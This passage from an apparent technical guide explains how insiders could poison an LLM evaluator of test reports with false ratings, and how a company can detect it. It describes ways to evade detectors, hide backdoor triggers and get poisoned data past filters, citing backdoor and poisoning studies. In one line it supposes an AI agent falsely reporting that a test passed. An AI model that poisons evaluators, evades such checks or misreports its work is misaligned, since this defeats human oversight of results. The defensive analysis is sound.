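The most direct protection is to keep people from rating reports whose grades affect them. The refund team would rate only reports on other modules, and outside testers would not review rivals on the same task. But the people with a stake often know the most. The refund developers, for example, are the most likely to spot that a report describes a failure incorrectly. The company can let them write comments for a neutral rater, which keeps some of their knowledge but also lets them try to persuade the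 rater. A small company may have no neutral rater who understands the module.

### Capping each rater's weight

A weight cap limits how much one person can contribute to what the evaluator learns. If the cap is 5 and someone submits 100 ratings, each rating counts as 0.05. Neither study of Chatbot Arena tested a cap, so its effect here is calculated rather than measured, using the same frequency matcher as before.

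Suppose 50 people rate refund reports and one of them is dishonest. The other 49 submit 98 ratings, of which about 30% are "good". As often happens, a few people submit most of the ratings. Four specialists submit 15 each, 38 people submit one each and seven submit none. The dishonest rater submits 100 false "good" ratings.

| Cap on one person's refund ratings | Total weight of honest ratings | Approval after the attack | Standard error of honest approval | False raters needed to exceed 50% |
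|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 65% | 4.6 points | 1 |
| 15 | 98 | 39% | 4.6 points | 3 |
| 5 | 58 | 36% | 5.3 points | 5 |
| 1 | 42 | 32% | 6.7 points | 17 |

In this example, a cap of 15 ratings per person removes most of the damage without affecting honest raters, because none of them exceeds it. Lowering the cap to 1 makes the attack much harder for a group, but it gives each specialist only as much influence as someone who has read one report and increases the standard error by almost half. That increase probably overstates the loss in precision, because a specialist's 15 ratings all reflect the same personal standards and so contain less information than 15 ratings from different people. The loss of expertise is harder to quantify.

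The cap has to apply to each module separately. The 50 raters submitted 10,000 ratings, an average of 200 each. The dishonest rater submitted only 100, so a cap of 200 on each person's total would not have limited them. If the attack targets a turn of phrase instead of a module, the company won't know which ratings to count together, and a cap gives much less protection.

How the company applies a cap depends on how ratings reach the evaluator. In fine-tuning, the company can multiply each example's loss by the rating's weight, and a Bradley–Terry model can weight comparisons in the same way. A prompt either includes an example or leaves it out, so the company can instead limit each prompt to one example per rater. One person's three false ratings of gift-card reports would then fill only one of the five places, but three members of the gift-card team could still fill three.

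### Colleagues instead of a crowd

Internal raters are easier to control than visitors to a public site, but each has more influence on the results. A person who rates as much as everyone else supplies 2% of the ratings in a group of 50, and about 0.0002% on a site with 477,322 users. A company therefore can't rely on having enough honest raters to make a dishonest rater's effect negligible.

An employee who fabricates ratings risks losing their job, whereas an attacker on a public site who loses an account can buy another. The threat of dismissal works only if the company can prove that the ratings were dishonest rather than just generous. Clear logs and a written rule against rating one's own module help, because breaking such a rule is easier to prove than dishonesty.

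The greater difference is in motive. A stranger who wants to manipulate Chatbot Arena has to recruit or pay helpers, whereas a release deadline gives a whole team the same reason to inflate ratings without anyone organising it. In the example with a cap of 1, twelve members of the refund team would raise approval to 46%, just short of passing. Adding five people from another team with the same deadline would push approval past the threshold. The company can cap the team's combined weight. If the twelve together count as three people, approval reaches only 35%. An honest team would also lose most of its influence, so this makes sense only for reports in which the team has a clear interest.

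Huang and colleagues write that an open crowd resembles real users, while selected raters give more control over qualifications and incentives but may judge differently from the public. They cite a study in which crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated generated text very differently from school teachers. Test reports are unusual because their real users are the company's own developers. Replacing these developers with paid outsiders would remove the shared deadline, but the evaluator would then learn what outsiders think of a report rather than whether it helps a developer fix the defect.

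The company can also reduce the incentive to submit false ratings. If a low grade automatically delays a release by a week, every team near a deadline has a reason to cheat. The temptation is smaller if a low grade instead brings in a senior tester who can release a sound build within a few hours. This takes up the tester's time, and the company has to make sure that the tester doesn't report to the manager whose deadline is at stake.

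## Finding fabricated ratings before the evaluator learns from them

Identity checks and weight caps limit how many false ratings one person can add, but developers with genuine accounts can still submit some. The payments company can look for these false ratings before it trains the evaluator. It makes sense to start with checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, because a rating that differs from everyone else's may still be honest. The company can first compare ratings with facts, then mix in reports of known quality, look for patterns among raters, and finally have neutral people re-rate a random sample.

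### Comparing ratings with facts

A rating is an opinion, but it often implies something that a program can check. A developer who rates a defect report good implies that it contains usable steps for reproducing the defect. The company can therefore list good ratings of reports that have no steps, that name a build other than the one in the logs, or that describe a failure that doesn't occur when a program repeats the steps. It can also list bad ratings of reports whose defects developers later confirmed.

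This would catch much of the refund team's attack, because reports on the refund module tend to leave out the steps. The list would also include some honest ratings from developers who know the module well enough not to need the steps.

A contradiction counts against a rating only if the rater could have seen it. If a report claims that a test passed when the agent never ran it, a developer who believed the claim made an honest mistake. So did a developer who missed a defect that was discovered three weeks after the release. A broken build is not evidence against a good rating either, because the rating concerns only the report.

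Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, also limit this check. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs, ten reruns will all miss it 11% of the time, and bringing that below 5% takes 14. The program should therefore record such a defect as "not reproduced" rather than as false. Later confirmation is more reliable but slower, and the company has to consider who confirms the defect, because the refund team could close an inconvenient report as "not a defect" and so make its own bad rating look right.

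Checking facts can't settle matters of judgment, such as how serious a defect is. If a team consistently praises reports that call serious defects minor, this step will find nothing as long as the reports' factual statements are true.

### Mixing in reports of known quality

The company can have trusted testers grade some reports in advance, then mix these with the other reports that people rate. Suppose an honest rater matches the trusted grade 85% of the time, and a careless rater who clicks at random matches it 50% of the time. If each person rates ten of these reports and the company follows up with anyone who gets six or fewer right, it would catch 83% of the careless raters and wrongly question 5% of the honest ones, or two or three people out of 49. At nine minutes per report, rating these reports would take 50 raters 75 hours in total.

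A member of the refund team who dishonestly rates only refund reports will pass the check unless the reports with known grades include some on refunds. The team would probably recognise an invented report on its own module, or a real one from an old build. It is safer to have a trusted tester grade a few refund reports on the day they arrive, then send them to the raters as usual. The company should keep these reports separate from the ones it later uses to test the evaluator.

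### Estimating reliability from agreement

The company won't have trusted grades for most reports, but the Dawid–Skene model, from the late 1970s, estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings alone. As *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes, the model assumes that each report has a true verdict that nobody observes, and that each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely that person is to give each rating for each true verdict. If the only ratings are good and bad, the matrix reduces to two numbers: how often the rater recognises a good report and how often a bad one. A five-point scale needs 20 numbers per rater, and the full model often overfits small data sets, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014).

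The usual fitting procedure starts with the majority verdict on each report and uses those verdicts to estimate each rater's matrix. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). Suppose three careless raters, each right 60% of the time, call a report good, and a senior tester who is right 90% of the time calls it bad. The three raters' weights add up to 1.22, and the tester's weight is 2.20. If half of all reports are good, this one has a 27% chance of being good, even though a majority vote would call it good.

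Dawid–Skene works well even when some raters click at random. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added simulated spammers until they supplied half of all labels, and the method remained consistently robust.

Colluding raters can defeat the model because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. For example, three honest raters might each be right 80% of the time, while two friends agree in advance on an arbitrary verdict for every report. In the true explanation, the honest raters are fairly accurate and the friends are guessing, but under the model's assumption the friends' constant agreement is then a coincidence. In a false explanation, the friends are always right and the honest raters are guessing, so the honest raters' agreement is the coincidence. That coincidence is smaller, because any two honest raters agree on only 68% of reports,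 compared with 50% by chance. On average, each report makes the false explanation 1.7 times as likely relative to the true one, so after 20 reports it is tens of thousands of times as likely. With enough reports, the usual procedure settles on the false explanation, even though it starts from the majority verdict, and then lists the honest raters as unreliable.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a partial remedy that sorts raters into an honest and an adversarial group, then condenses the adversarial group's ratings into a single rating per report before combining them with the others. The two friends would count as one person and could no longer confirm each other. This works only if the sorting is right. A few reports of known quality help by showing which group is accurate.

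The refund team could also mislead the model without any unusual agreement. The model gives each person one confusion matrix for all reports, so a developer who rates other modules honestly earns a high weight and keeps it when lying about refunds. Suppose two refund developers, who are right 90% of the time on other modules, call a bad refund report good, and three other people, each right 80% of the time, call it bad. The model gives the report a 56% chance of being good, whereas a majority vote would call it bad. The company can avoid this by treating each developer as two raters, one for their own module and one for everything else, although it may have too few ratings to estimate how accurate developers are on their own modules.

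The model also needs several ratings of the same report. If the company's 10,000 ratings cover 10,000 different reports, there is no agreement to measure.

### Bursts, near-duplicates and groups that agree

The logs record when people rate and what they rate together. If the refund module's 100 genuine ratings arrived at random over a year, there would be about two a week, and eight or more would arrive in the same week only about once every 900 weeks. A hundred false ratings just before a deadline would therefore be obvious, but a team that spread 41 false ratings over the year would add less than one a week. Honest ratings also cluster before releases, when people read the reports.

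When one person rates several near-identical reports, their opinion counts several times. This matters most for evaluators that retrieve similar examples and add them to the prompt. The company can use an embedding model to group these reports, then keep one rating per person for each group. It can do this without accusing anyone, because successive builds naturally produce similar reports.

Duplicates also make it possible to compare each rater's ratings with their own earlier ones. If a developer rated a gift-card report bad in May and three nearly identical ones good in the week of a deadline, a lenient personal standard can't explain the change. The developer may have a good explanation, but the change is better evidence of fabrication than a disagreement with other raters.

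Raters who agree with each other and with nobody else may be colluding, but a search through many pairs can also turn up honest raters who agree by chance. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of agreeing on 20 reports in a row. Fifty raters form 1,225 pairs, so if every pair shares 20 reports, there is a 42% chance that at least one honest pair agrees on all of them. With 30 shared reports, the chance falls to about 1%.

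This calculation wrongly treats all reports as equally difficult to rate. *CleanRM* (2026), a paper about training reward models on noisy feedback, notes that people readily agree on an answer that breaks an explicit instruction but differ over two reasonable answers with different strengths. Everyone will fail a report with no steps, so agreement on it is uninformative. The useful reports are those on which the pair agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. Even then, the two may know the module and be the only ones who noticed a mistake.

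Attackers can also hide fabricated ratings among normal ones. Min and colleagues tried a test that flags a Chatbot Arena account if its votes would be improbable for an ordinary user. The test initially worked against their most effective attack. When the attacker cast about 20% of the votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. A refund developer who rates other modules honestly as part of the job already has a far larger share of normal ratings.

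### Re-rating a random sample

Re-rating a random sample of reports can find attacks that leave no pattern in the logs. If a share p of the ratings is false, a random sample of n contains at least one false rating with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 1% false, a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance. If the new raters recognise only half of the false ratings, the company needs a sample of 598 for the same chance of finding one. At nine minutes per report, the smaller sample takes about 45 hours and the larger about 90. The new raters must not see the original rating, and they should have no stake in the report's grade.

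A sample of 299 ratings contains three false ones on average, so about 97 would remain in the file. The sample is also likely to miss a small attack on a rare subject. If the gift-card team has submitted only three false ratings, which was enough to supply most of the examples in a prompt, the sample has a 9% chance of containing any of them. The company should therefore also check every rating from modules that have only a few. The gift-card module has five, including the false ones, and checking them takes 45 minutes.

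Re-rating a sample that contains false ratings may not identify them, because honest raters also disagree with each other. If honest raters agree on 68% of reports, a second rater will disagree with about 95 of the 296 honest ratings in the sample, which makes the three false ratings hard to pick out.

The direction of the changes is more informative. When honest people disagree, the second rater is as likely to raise a verdict as to lower it, but after a campaign to inflate grades, most changes lower the verdict. After the attack, half of the refund module's 200 ratings are false. If new raters checked 40 of the 200 at random, they would on average change about 17 from good to bad and three from bad to good. If all the ratings were honest, a split that uneven would occur about once in 800 tries. The check takes six hours of work and gives strong evidence that something is wrong in the module,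 but it doesn't identify the false ratings. If the company checks a hundred modules this way, it should expect an occasional false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector flags 90% of false ratings and 5% of honest ones. In a set of 10,000 ratings, 100 of them false, it would flag 90 false ratings and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the flagged ratings would be false.

The detector does poorly over the whole file because honest ratings outnumber false ones by 99 to 1. It does much better in the refund module, where false ratings are common. Of the 100 honest and 100 false ratings there, it flags five honest ones and 90 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. It is therefore better to find the suspicious module first, for example by re-rating, and then examine single ratings. Reducing false alarms also helps more than catching the last few false ratings. If the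 detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest ratings instead of 5%, 65% of its alarms over the whole file would be right.

Ordinary errors in ratings can be far more common than fabricated ratings. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4%, 3.6%, 39% and 48% of the labels in four public preference data sets are wrong. An error rate of 48% would make labels hardly more accurate than coin tosses, so that estimate probably counts some legitimate disagreement as error. Still, a detector of "wrong" ratings would mostly flag honest ratings in a data set like that.

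### How detectors have performed on poisoned preferences

Tests on poisoned data suggest that a 90% detection rate is optimistic. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on preference pairs poisoned to bias image-generation models. Four looked for statistically unusual images or unusual differences between images. The other two used a reward model trained on clean data and looked for preferred images that it scored unusually low. At a 1% false alarm rate, every detector caught less than 7% of the poisoned pairs. At a 5% rate, the best caught 23.8%. The table applies these rates to the company's 10,000 ratings.

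| Detector | False ratings caught, out of 100 | Honest ratings flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical detector, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Best image detector, 5% false alarms | 24 | 495 | 5% |
| Best image detector, 1% false alarms | 6 | 99 | 6% |

Even these rates may overstate how well the detector works, because the poisoned and clean images came from different generators and the detector may have used that difference to separate them.

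Re-rating would also have failed. Duan and colleagues altered the preferred images slightly, so that they looked normal to people but resembled the attacker's target to the reward model. Three new annotators judged 120 poisoned pairs without knowing their origin. Their combined verdict matched the planted preference in 91.67% of pairs, and they flagged only one pair as odd. Checks with known answers wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because the raters were honest.

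The vendor might be able to poison the evaluator without fabricating ratings, by adding a trigger to excellent reports and letting honest developers praise them. The refund team can't do this. When Tong and colleagues added triggers to answers that deserved their top scores, the effect on a text judge was small. The image attack was stronger partly because the researchers knew which model the reward model was built on and tuned the images to it.

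A more promising detector starts from a small set of trusted ratings. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how a reward model's error on the trusted set would change if training gave one rating slightly more weight. A rating is suspect if the extra weight would raise the error. They reversed 6.56% of 15,000 human choices to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Their method detected the reversed choices better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors did. The method needs access to the model's weights, so it doesn't suit a company that only prompts a closed model.

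The trusted set has to include examples relevant to the suspected bias. To find the preference for length, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred a short, helpful answer. An auditor who doesn't suspect the refund module may have no refund reports in the trusted set, and the method would then have little data for detecting fabricated ratings of those reports.

In the original data, without planted errors, people judged 47 of 100 flagged choices to be mislabelled. That is much better than 15%, but errors are much more common in that data set, where published estimates range from around 20% to 39%. The same method would probably do worse on a file with 1% fabricated ratings.

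An attacker who knows the defence can also stay below its threshold. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers got past conventional defences by reversing 0.3% of preference labels, which would be 30 of the company's ratings.

### Selecting or rewriting the reports

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that training only on high-quality data doesn't reliably remove poison. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones and used a scoring model to discard the lowest-quality texts before fine-tuning. The poison was meant to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

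A quality filter that discarded 30% of the data left only 6% of the openly harmful examples. But when the researchers rewrote the examples to score well on quality, over 90% of them survived a filter that discarded 90% of the data. If the filter kept 200 of the 2,000 examples, about 91 of those 200 were poisoned, so the poisoning rate rose from 5% to about 45%. Filtering raised the average harmfulness of one model's answers from 2.55 to 3.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, but hardly changed it for the other two models. The rewritten examples also survived two other quality scorers that the researchers hadn't used when rewriting them.

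Li and colleagues studied training text, not ratings. Someone who only rates reports can't rewrite them, but the vendor can, and its polished reports would easily pass a quality filter. A filter would also be a poor choice for an evaluator, which needs examples of bad reports to learn to recognize them. If the company discarded every refund report without steps, it would remove the team's false ratings but also the honest ones that explain why such reports fail.

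Filters can fail even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model write short answers to ordinary questions while instructed to love a target such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that hinted at the target, but models trained on the rest still came to favour it. None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped this, including an LLM filter given a full description of the attack. A classifier trained on poisoned examples identified their source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible sources. However, most of these data sets were entirely poisoned, and the effect weakened as the share of poisoned answers fell, so the result is weak evidence about data sets that are only 1% poisoned. The researchers recommend tracing where data comes from and auditing the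 model after training, in addition to filtering.

Rewriting works better against inserted triggers. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example, with similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and four models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. In the one setting they timed, the whole process took 38.5% longer. For test reports, rewriting could remove a rare word or a distinctive layout. It would leave the false ratings as they were, and it couldn't remove the name of the refund module without making the report useless. A rewriter might also fix the unclear sentences that caused a report's bad rating, so the evaluator would learn to fail clear reports.

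### What to do with flagged ratings

The company shouldn't reverse a flagged rating. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public data sets. The best method overall had six reward models vote on each human choice and removed the choices that most of the models disagreed with. On one safety data set, removing these choices raised the trained model's average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing them lowered it to 3.2. Some of the flagged choices had been right, and others came from vague prompts for which neither answer was good. A single LLM judge was less reliable, and on one data set removing the choices it rejected made the trained model worse.

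These results concern ordinary errors, not attacks. Yeh and Li note that they couldn't measure how many bad choices each method caught or how many good ones it wrongly flagged, because nobody knows the correct labels. Public reward models also contain little information about a payments company's refund module.

A cautious company would set flagged ratings aside, train without them for now, and ask a neutral person to rate the same reports. With the hypothetical detector, re-rating all 585 would take about 88 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for the whole file. The company doesn't have to find every false rating, because approval of refund reports drops back to 50% once it removes 60 of the team's 100. Removing all 585 flagged ratings would bring approval down to about 37%. The best image detector would have removed only 24 of the 100 and left refund reports passing.

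Permanent removal of flagged ratings mainly hurts people who disagree with their colleagues, because most detectors measure disagreement. A flagged rating may come from the only developer who noticed that a report misdescribes a failure. If the company discards that rating, the evaluator learns the majority's mistake.

A second signal makes an accusation less likely to be wrong. If another detector had the same error rates and worked independently of the first, 77% of the ratings flagged by both would be false. In practice, two detectors that react to disagreement will flag many of the same honest people, so the second signal should be of a different kind, such as a contradiction with the logs or disagreement that serves the rater's interests. An honest strict rater is strict about every module, so it is suspicious when a refund developer is strict about everything except refunds.

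The company should then ask the rater for reasons before it decides, and have someone outside the rater's management line judge the answer. If the rater can point to a line in the report that supports the rating, the rating should go back into the file, even if everyone else disagrees. On questions of judgment, the company can keep both ratings. An evaluator trained on one good and one bad rating of the same report will give uncertain ratings to similar reports, which is appropriate if the experts are unsure too.

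## Testing a trained evaluator for poisoning

Screening will miss some fabricated ratings, so the payments company also has to test the evaluator that learned from them. It can do this using only the grades the evaluator gives to chosen reports, so the same tests work whether the ratings entered through fine-tuning, the prompt or calibration.

### Why average agreement is not enough

An LLM judge can have high average agreement with human ratings, which Al Masoud and colleagues describe as a key sign of good performance, and still make large errors on a small group of reports. Suppose the evaluator agrees with trusted graders on 85% of reports, including 85% of refund reports. After the attack it passes every refund report, although the trusted graders would fail 70% of them, so agreement on refund reports drops to 30%. Refund reports are 1% of the total, so overall agreement drops to 84.45%.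 On a sample of 1,000 reports, the standard error of overall agreement is 1.1 points, twice the size of the drop.

General benchmarks reveal even less. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples all belonged to one task, such as writing a poem from a title, and contained something the attacker wanted to plant, such as a year or a country. The task itself was the only trigger. Under the most effective attack on each model, 11 of the 12 put the planted content in more than 70% of their poems. On average, it appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to other tasks. The poisoned models' scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the originals' by 1.0 point on average and 3.4 at most, and 16 of the 36 scores went up.

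These models wrote poems and stories and did not grade anything. The average success rate across all versions of the attack was 38.8%. In three of the models, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% of the time when the researchers trained the whole model. Benchmark scores were similar for both methods, so they could not be used to tell which models the attack had affected. LoRA needs little compute, so a company that fine-tunes its own evaluator may well use it.

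A benchmark for judges is closer to the evaluator's job, but it can also mislead. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) reworded rubrics in ways that made a judge less accurate on other data without lowering its benchmark score, a failure they call rubric-induced preference drift. They checked each rubric on one set of human preferences, the benchmark, and then used it on another, the target data. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell 27.9 points on the target data, from 82.6% to 54.7%. With the same judge, the falls for the other three pairs of data sets were smaller, between 4.6 and 9.5 points.

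Ding and colleagues produced these rubrics in a way that resembles rating fraud more than the headline result suggests. They showed a language model cases from the target data that the judge had decided correctly, labelled them as mistakes, and asked for a better rubric. False ratings could mislead MLflow's instruction-rewriting optimizers in a similar way. However, the researchers then chose, from many candidates, the rubric that did the most damage without lowering the benchmark score, which a rater couldn't do.

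Adding a second benchmark roughly halved the damage on the two helpfulness tasks but made no difference in the worst case. Giving the judge correctly graded examples reduced the worst fall only to 25.3 points, and a majority vote of three judges only to 25.7. The payments company should therefore test the evaluator on its own reports, checking each kind of report separately.

### A reference set outside the rating channel

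To test a trained evaluator for poisoning, the company needs a reference set of reports graded by trusted people. These grades must never be used as training data, prompt examples or calibration anchors. The graders should have no stake in the reports and should not see the evaluator's grade first. The people who train the evaluator should not use the set to choose between versions, because after enough such choices, a version will win partly because it happens to suit those reports.

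A random sample of 400 reports would contain only about four on refunds. The company could instead take 40 from each of the ten modules where a wrong grade would do the most harm. At nine minutes per report, one grader would need 60 hours and three would need 180 in total. Averaging three graders' ratings would raise the reliability of a textuality score from 0.49 to 0.74, according to the formula for averaged ratings, so the extra time is probably worthwhile.

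For each module, the company should pick the reports at random from its logs. If it picked them from the reports developers chose to rate, the refund team could influence the selection. The set also needs new reports every month or so, because last year's reports can't show how the evaluator treats a phrase that the vendor's agent started using last week.

### Comparing versions by subgroup

Before each update, the company can have the old and new evaluators grade the same reference reports, then compare their grades by report writer, development team, writing style and type of defect. Because both grade the same reports, differences in report quality cancel out.

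Suppose the old evaluator passes 12 of the 40 refund reports and the updated one passes 26, with 15 reports changing from fail to pass and one from pass to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 1,900 tries. If the trusted graders also passed most of the 15 reports, the old evaluator was too strict and the update improved it. If they failed most of them, the update made the evaluator worse.

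This test can't rule out poisoning in a very small subgroup. Even if all five reports in a group of five gift-card reports change in the same direction, that would happen by chance once in 16 tries. The company may have to grade every gift-card report it can find, and even then successive reports may be so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

Comparing each version only with the previous one also misses gradual poisoning. If false ratings raise the grades of refund reports by 0.05 points in each monthly update, no single change looks unusual, but after a year the grades are 0.6 points higher. The company should keep an early version and compare every new one with it too. If the early version was already biased, only a comparison with the trusted grades can reveal it.

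### Changing one feature at a time

A paired test can show what the evaluator is responding to. The company takes a report, makes a second version that differs in one irrelevant feature, and has the evaluator grade both. Subgroup tests can't show this because they compare reports that differ in many ways.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used such pairs to test whether reward models and LLM judges favor length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They also asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature, because a feature that seems irrelevant may be useful to readers. Reward models and people both strongly preferred answers with lists, and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five features, models disagreed with the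 human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The same study shows that a benchmark score is a poor measure of this kind of bias. Further training against the five features reduced the average gap between how often models and people preferred them from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the overall score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same.

It is hard to make pairs of test reports that differ in only one feature. A program can add a fixed closing sentence without changing anything else, but changing the tone usually takes a language model, which may also correct the grammar or drop a detail. *RATE* (2024) handles this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, the second removes it from that version, and the test compares the two rewrites. Both have been through the rewriter, so its unintended changes should roughly cancel out.

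*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* started with 500 pairs of answers for each of 12 biases and had a strong model check that the better answer was still better after rewriting. It also left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, except in the test for length. For test reports, the check should confirm that the steps, environment, result and severity of the defect are the same in both versions.

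The module's name is the most important feature for the refund team's attack. The company can test it by taking a report of a defect that could occur in any module, such as a button that doesn't respond, and changing "refund" to another module's name throughout. This doesn't work for defects that make sense only for refunds.

Suppose the company makes 200 pairs, and the version with the suspected feature scores 0.3 points higher on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 1/√200 = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, and if the feature had no effect on the evaluator's scores, a difference this large would occur only a few times in 100,000 tests. With a release gate at 4, the feature would let a report that deserves 3.7 pass.

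Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the company compared 200 reports that have the feature with 200 others that don't, and grades had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference in average grade would be 0.15. A difference of 0.3 would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and it might reflect the quality of the reports rather than the feature.

The standard error of 0.07 assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs come from 20 groups of ten near-identical reports, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 36 independent pairs. The standard error then rises to 0.17, and the same 0.3 could be due to chance.

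The average can also hide the pattern that matters most, which is a large gain on a few reports. It is 0.3 points if every report gains 0.3, but also if one report in ten gains 3 and the others gain nothing. A gain of 3 points would raise a report's score from 1 to 4, so the auditor should look at the individual differences, starting with the worst reports.

### Testing many features

An auditor who doesn't know which feature to suspect will test many. If 100 irrelevant features have no effect and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, about five will look suspicious. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This makes a false alarm anywhere in the set unlikely, but it also makes real biases harder to find. The table assumes a true bias of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.

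| Features tested | Smallest difference that counts, 200 pairs | Chance of finding the bias, 200 pairs | Chance of finding the bias, 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 78% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 57% | 97% |

An observed difference of 0.3 would still be statistically significant after correcting for 1,000 tests, but barely. Extra pairs take little work when a program makes them, since the evaluator does the grading. The company can also test in two stages. It first tests 100 features without a correction, which leaves the biased one and about five false alarms. It then tests those six on 200 new pairs each and corrects for six tests. This finds the bias about 93% of the time, compared with 78% for a single round with a correction for all 100 tests, and uses 6% more pairs.

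Language models can suggest features to test. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a model add known biases to wrong answers, collected a judge's explanations of its mistakes, and had the first model infer from these which other biases the judge might have. They report 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges. These counts are probably too high, because the method accepts a bias if the judge makes even slightly more mistakes on the altered answers than on the originals. About half of all candidates with no effect would pass that test by chance. The list is still a useful source of candidates for a stricter test.

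### An evaluator that never saw the ratings

If a paired test finds a bias, the company still has to find out whether it came from the ratings. It can run the same pairs through the original model with the same instructions but no ratings. If that model also gives reports with the feature an extra 0.25 points, the ratings may have added nothing to the trained evaluator's 0.3, because the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.1 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. If the original model shows no preference, the bias came from the ratings or from the training process.

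To separate those two causes, the company can train another copy only on ratings from trusted people. This copy may be worse overall because it has fewer ratings, but it should not share a bias that came from the refund team. The company can also leave out one team's ratings and repeat the test. It should compare the result with that of a copy made without the same number of randomly chosen ratings from the same module, because removing any ratings changes an evaluator somewhat. For an evaluator that uses ratings in its prompt or for calibration, this takes little more than a new round of grading. A fine-tuned evaluator needs a new training run for each comparison.

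### What these tests miss

A paired test only finds features that somebody thought to test. If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 50 million possible combinations, and testing each on 200 pairs of reports would take 20 billion grades. The vendor could choose almost any trigger, but the refund team has far fewer options because it can't add a trigger to a report. The best place to start is therefore with the names of modules and components, and with common error messages.

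In theory, a trigger can be impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can activate the backdoor. The proof assumes that the attacker controls training, which raters don't, so the result matters mainly to a company that buys an evaluator someone else has trained.

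Evaluators that write feedback are harder to test than those that only give grades, because an auditor can subtract one grade from another but has to decide what to look for in a text. Sun and colleagues could search for the planted content because they had chosen it. Even a search for phrases from the poisoned data might fail. In one version of their attack, the poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, 82% of which were not in those examples. An evaluator might likewise learn to play down refund defects in words that no rater used. The company can reduce the problem by turning the feedback into figures it can compare between versions, such as how many defects the evaluator mentions and how serious it rates each one.

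The tests also fail if the reference grades are false. Suppose the company takes these grades from the same file as the training data, after the refund team's attack. In that file, 65% of refund reports are rated good, compared with 30% among honest ratings. A poisoned evaluator that passes every refund report agrees with 65% of the grades, while a clean one that fails them all agrees with 35%, so the company would conclude that the poisoned evaluator is better.

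Wu, Hong and colleagues studied this danger in an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They poisoned training data, test data or both, for three tasks and two small open models, at rates of 2 to 10%. In all 30 combinations, the model's benchmark score rose and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100% of new examples containing the trigger.

One of their scenarios applies even to a developer who keeps training and test data strictly apart. The attacker supplies both sets but puts the backdoor only in the training data, so a search of the test set would not find it. The attacker also adds the same shortcut to both sets, which helps the model answer correctly. Scores rose by 15 to 47 points, reaching at least 99% on two of the tasks. Keeping the reference set in a separate file is therefore not enough if the same people supplied the grades or chose the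 reports.

The score increases are less impressive than they look. For two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with one that had not been fine-tuned, and almost any relevant training would have raised scores. They also ran each configuration only once. When they trained with DPO instead, the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time.

One part of the study is closer to the refund team's attack than anything in *BadJudge*. The task was to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers selected texts that already mentioned AI and changed their labels to negative without editing the texts. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the two models called 99.67% and 100% of new AI-related texts negative. Accuracy on an unaltered benchmark was 73 to 74%, so the models had not learned to call everything negative. The poisoning rate was ten times the refund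 team's, and a tweet contains much less information than a test report. But the result shows that false labels on a naturally occurring topic can create a reliable backdoor.

### Poisoning and ordinary bias

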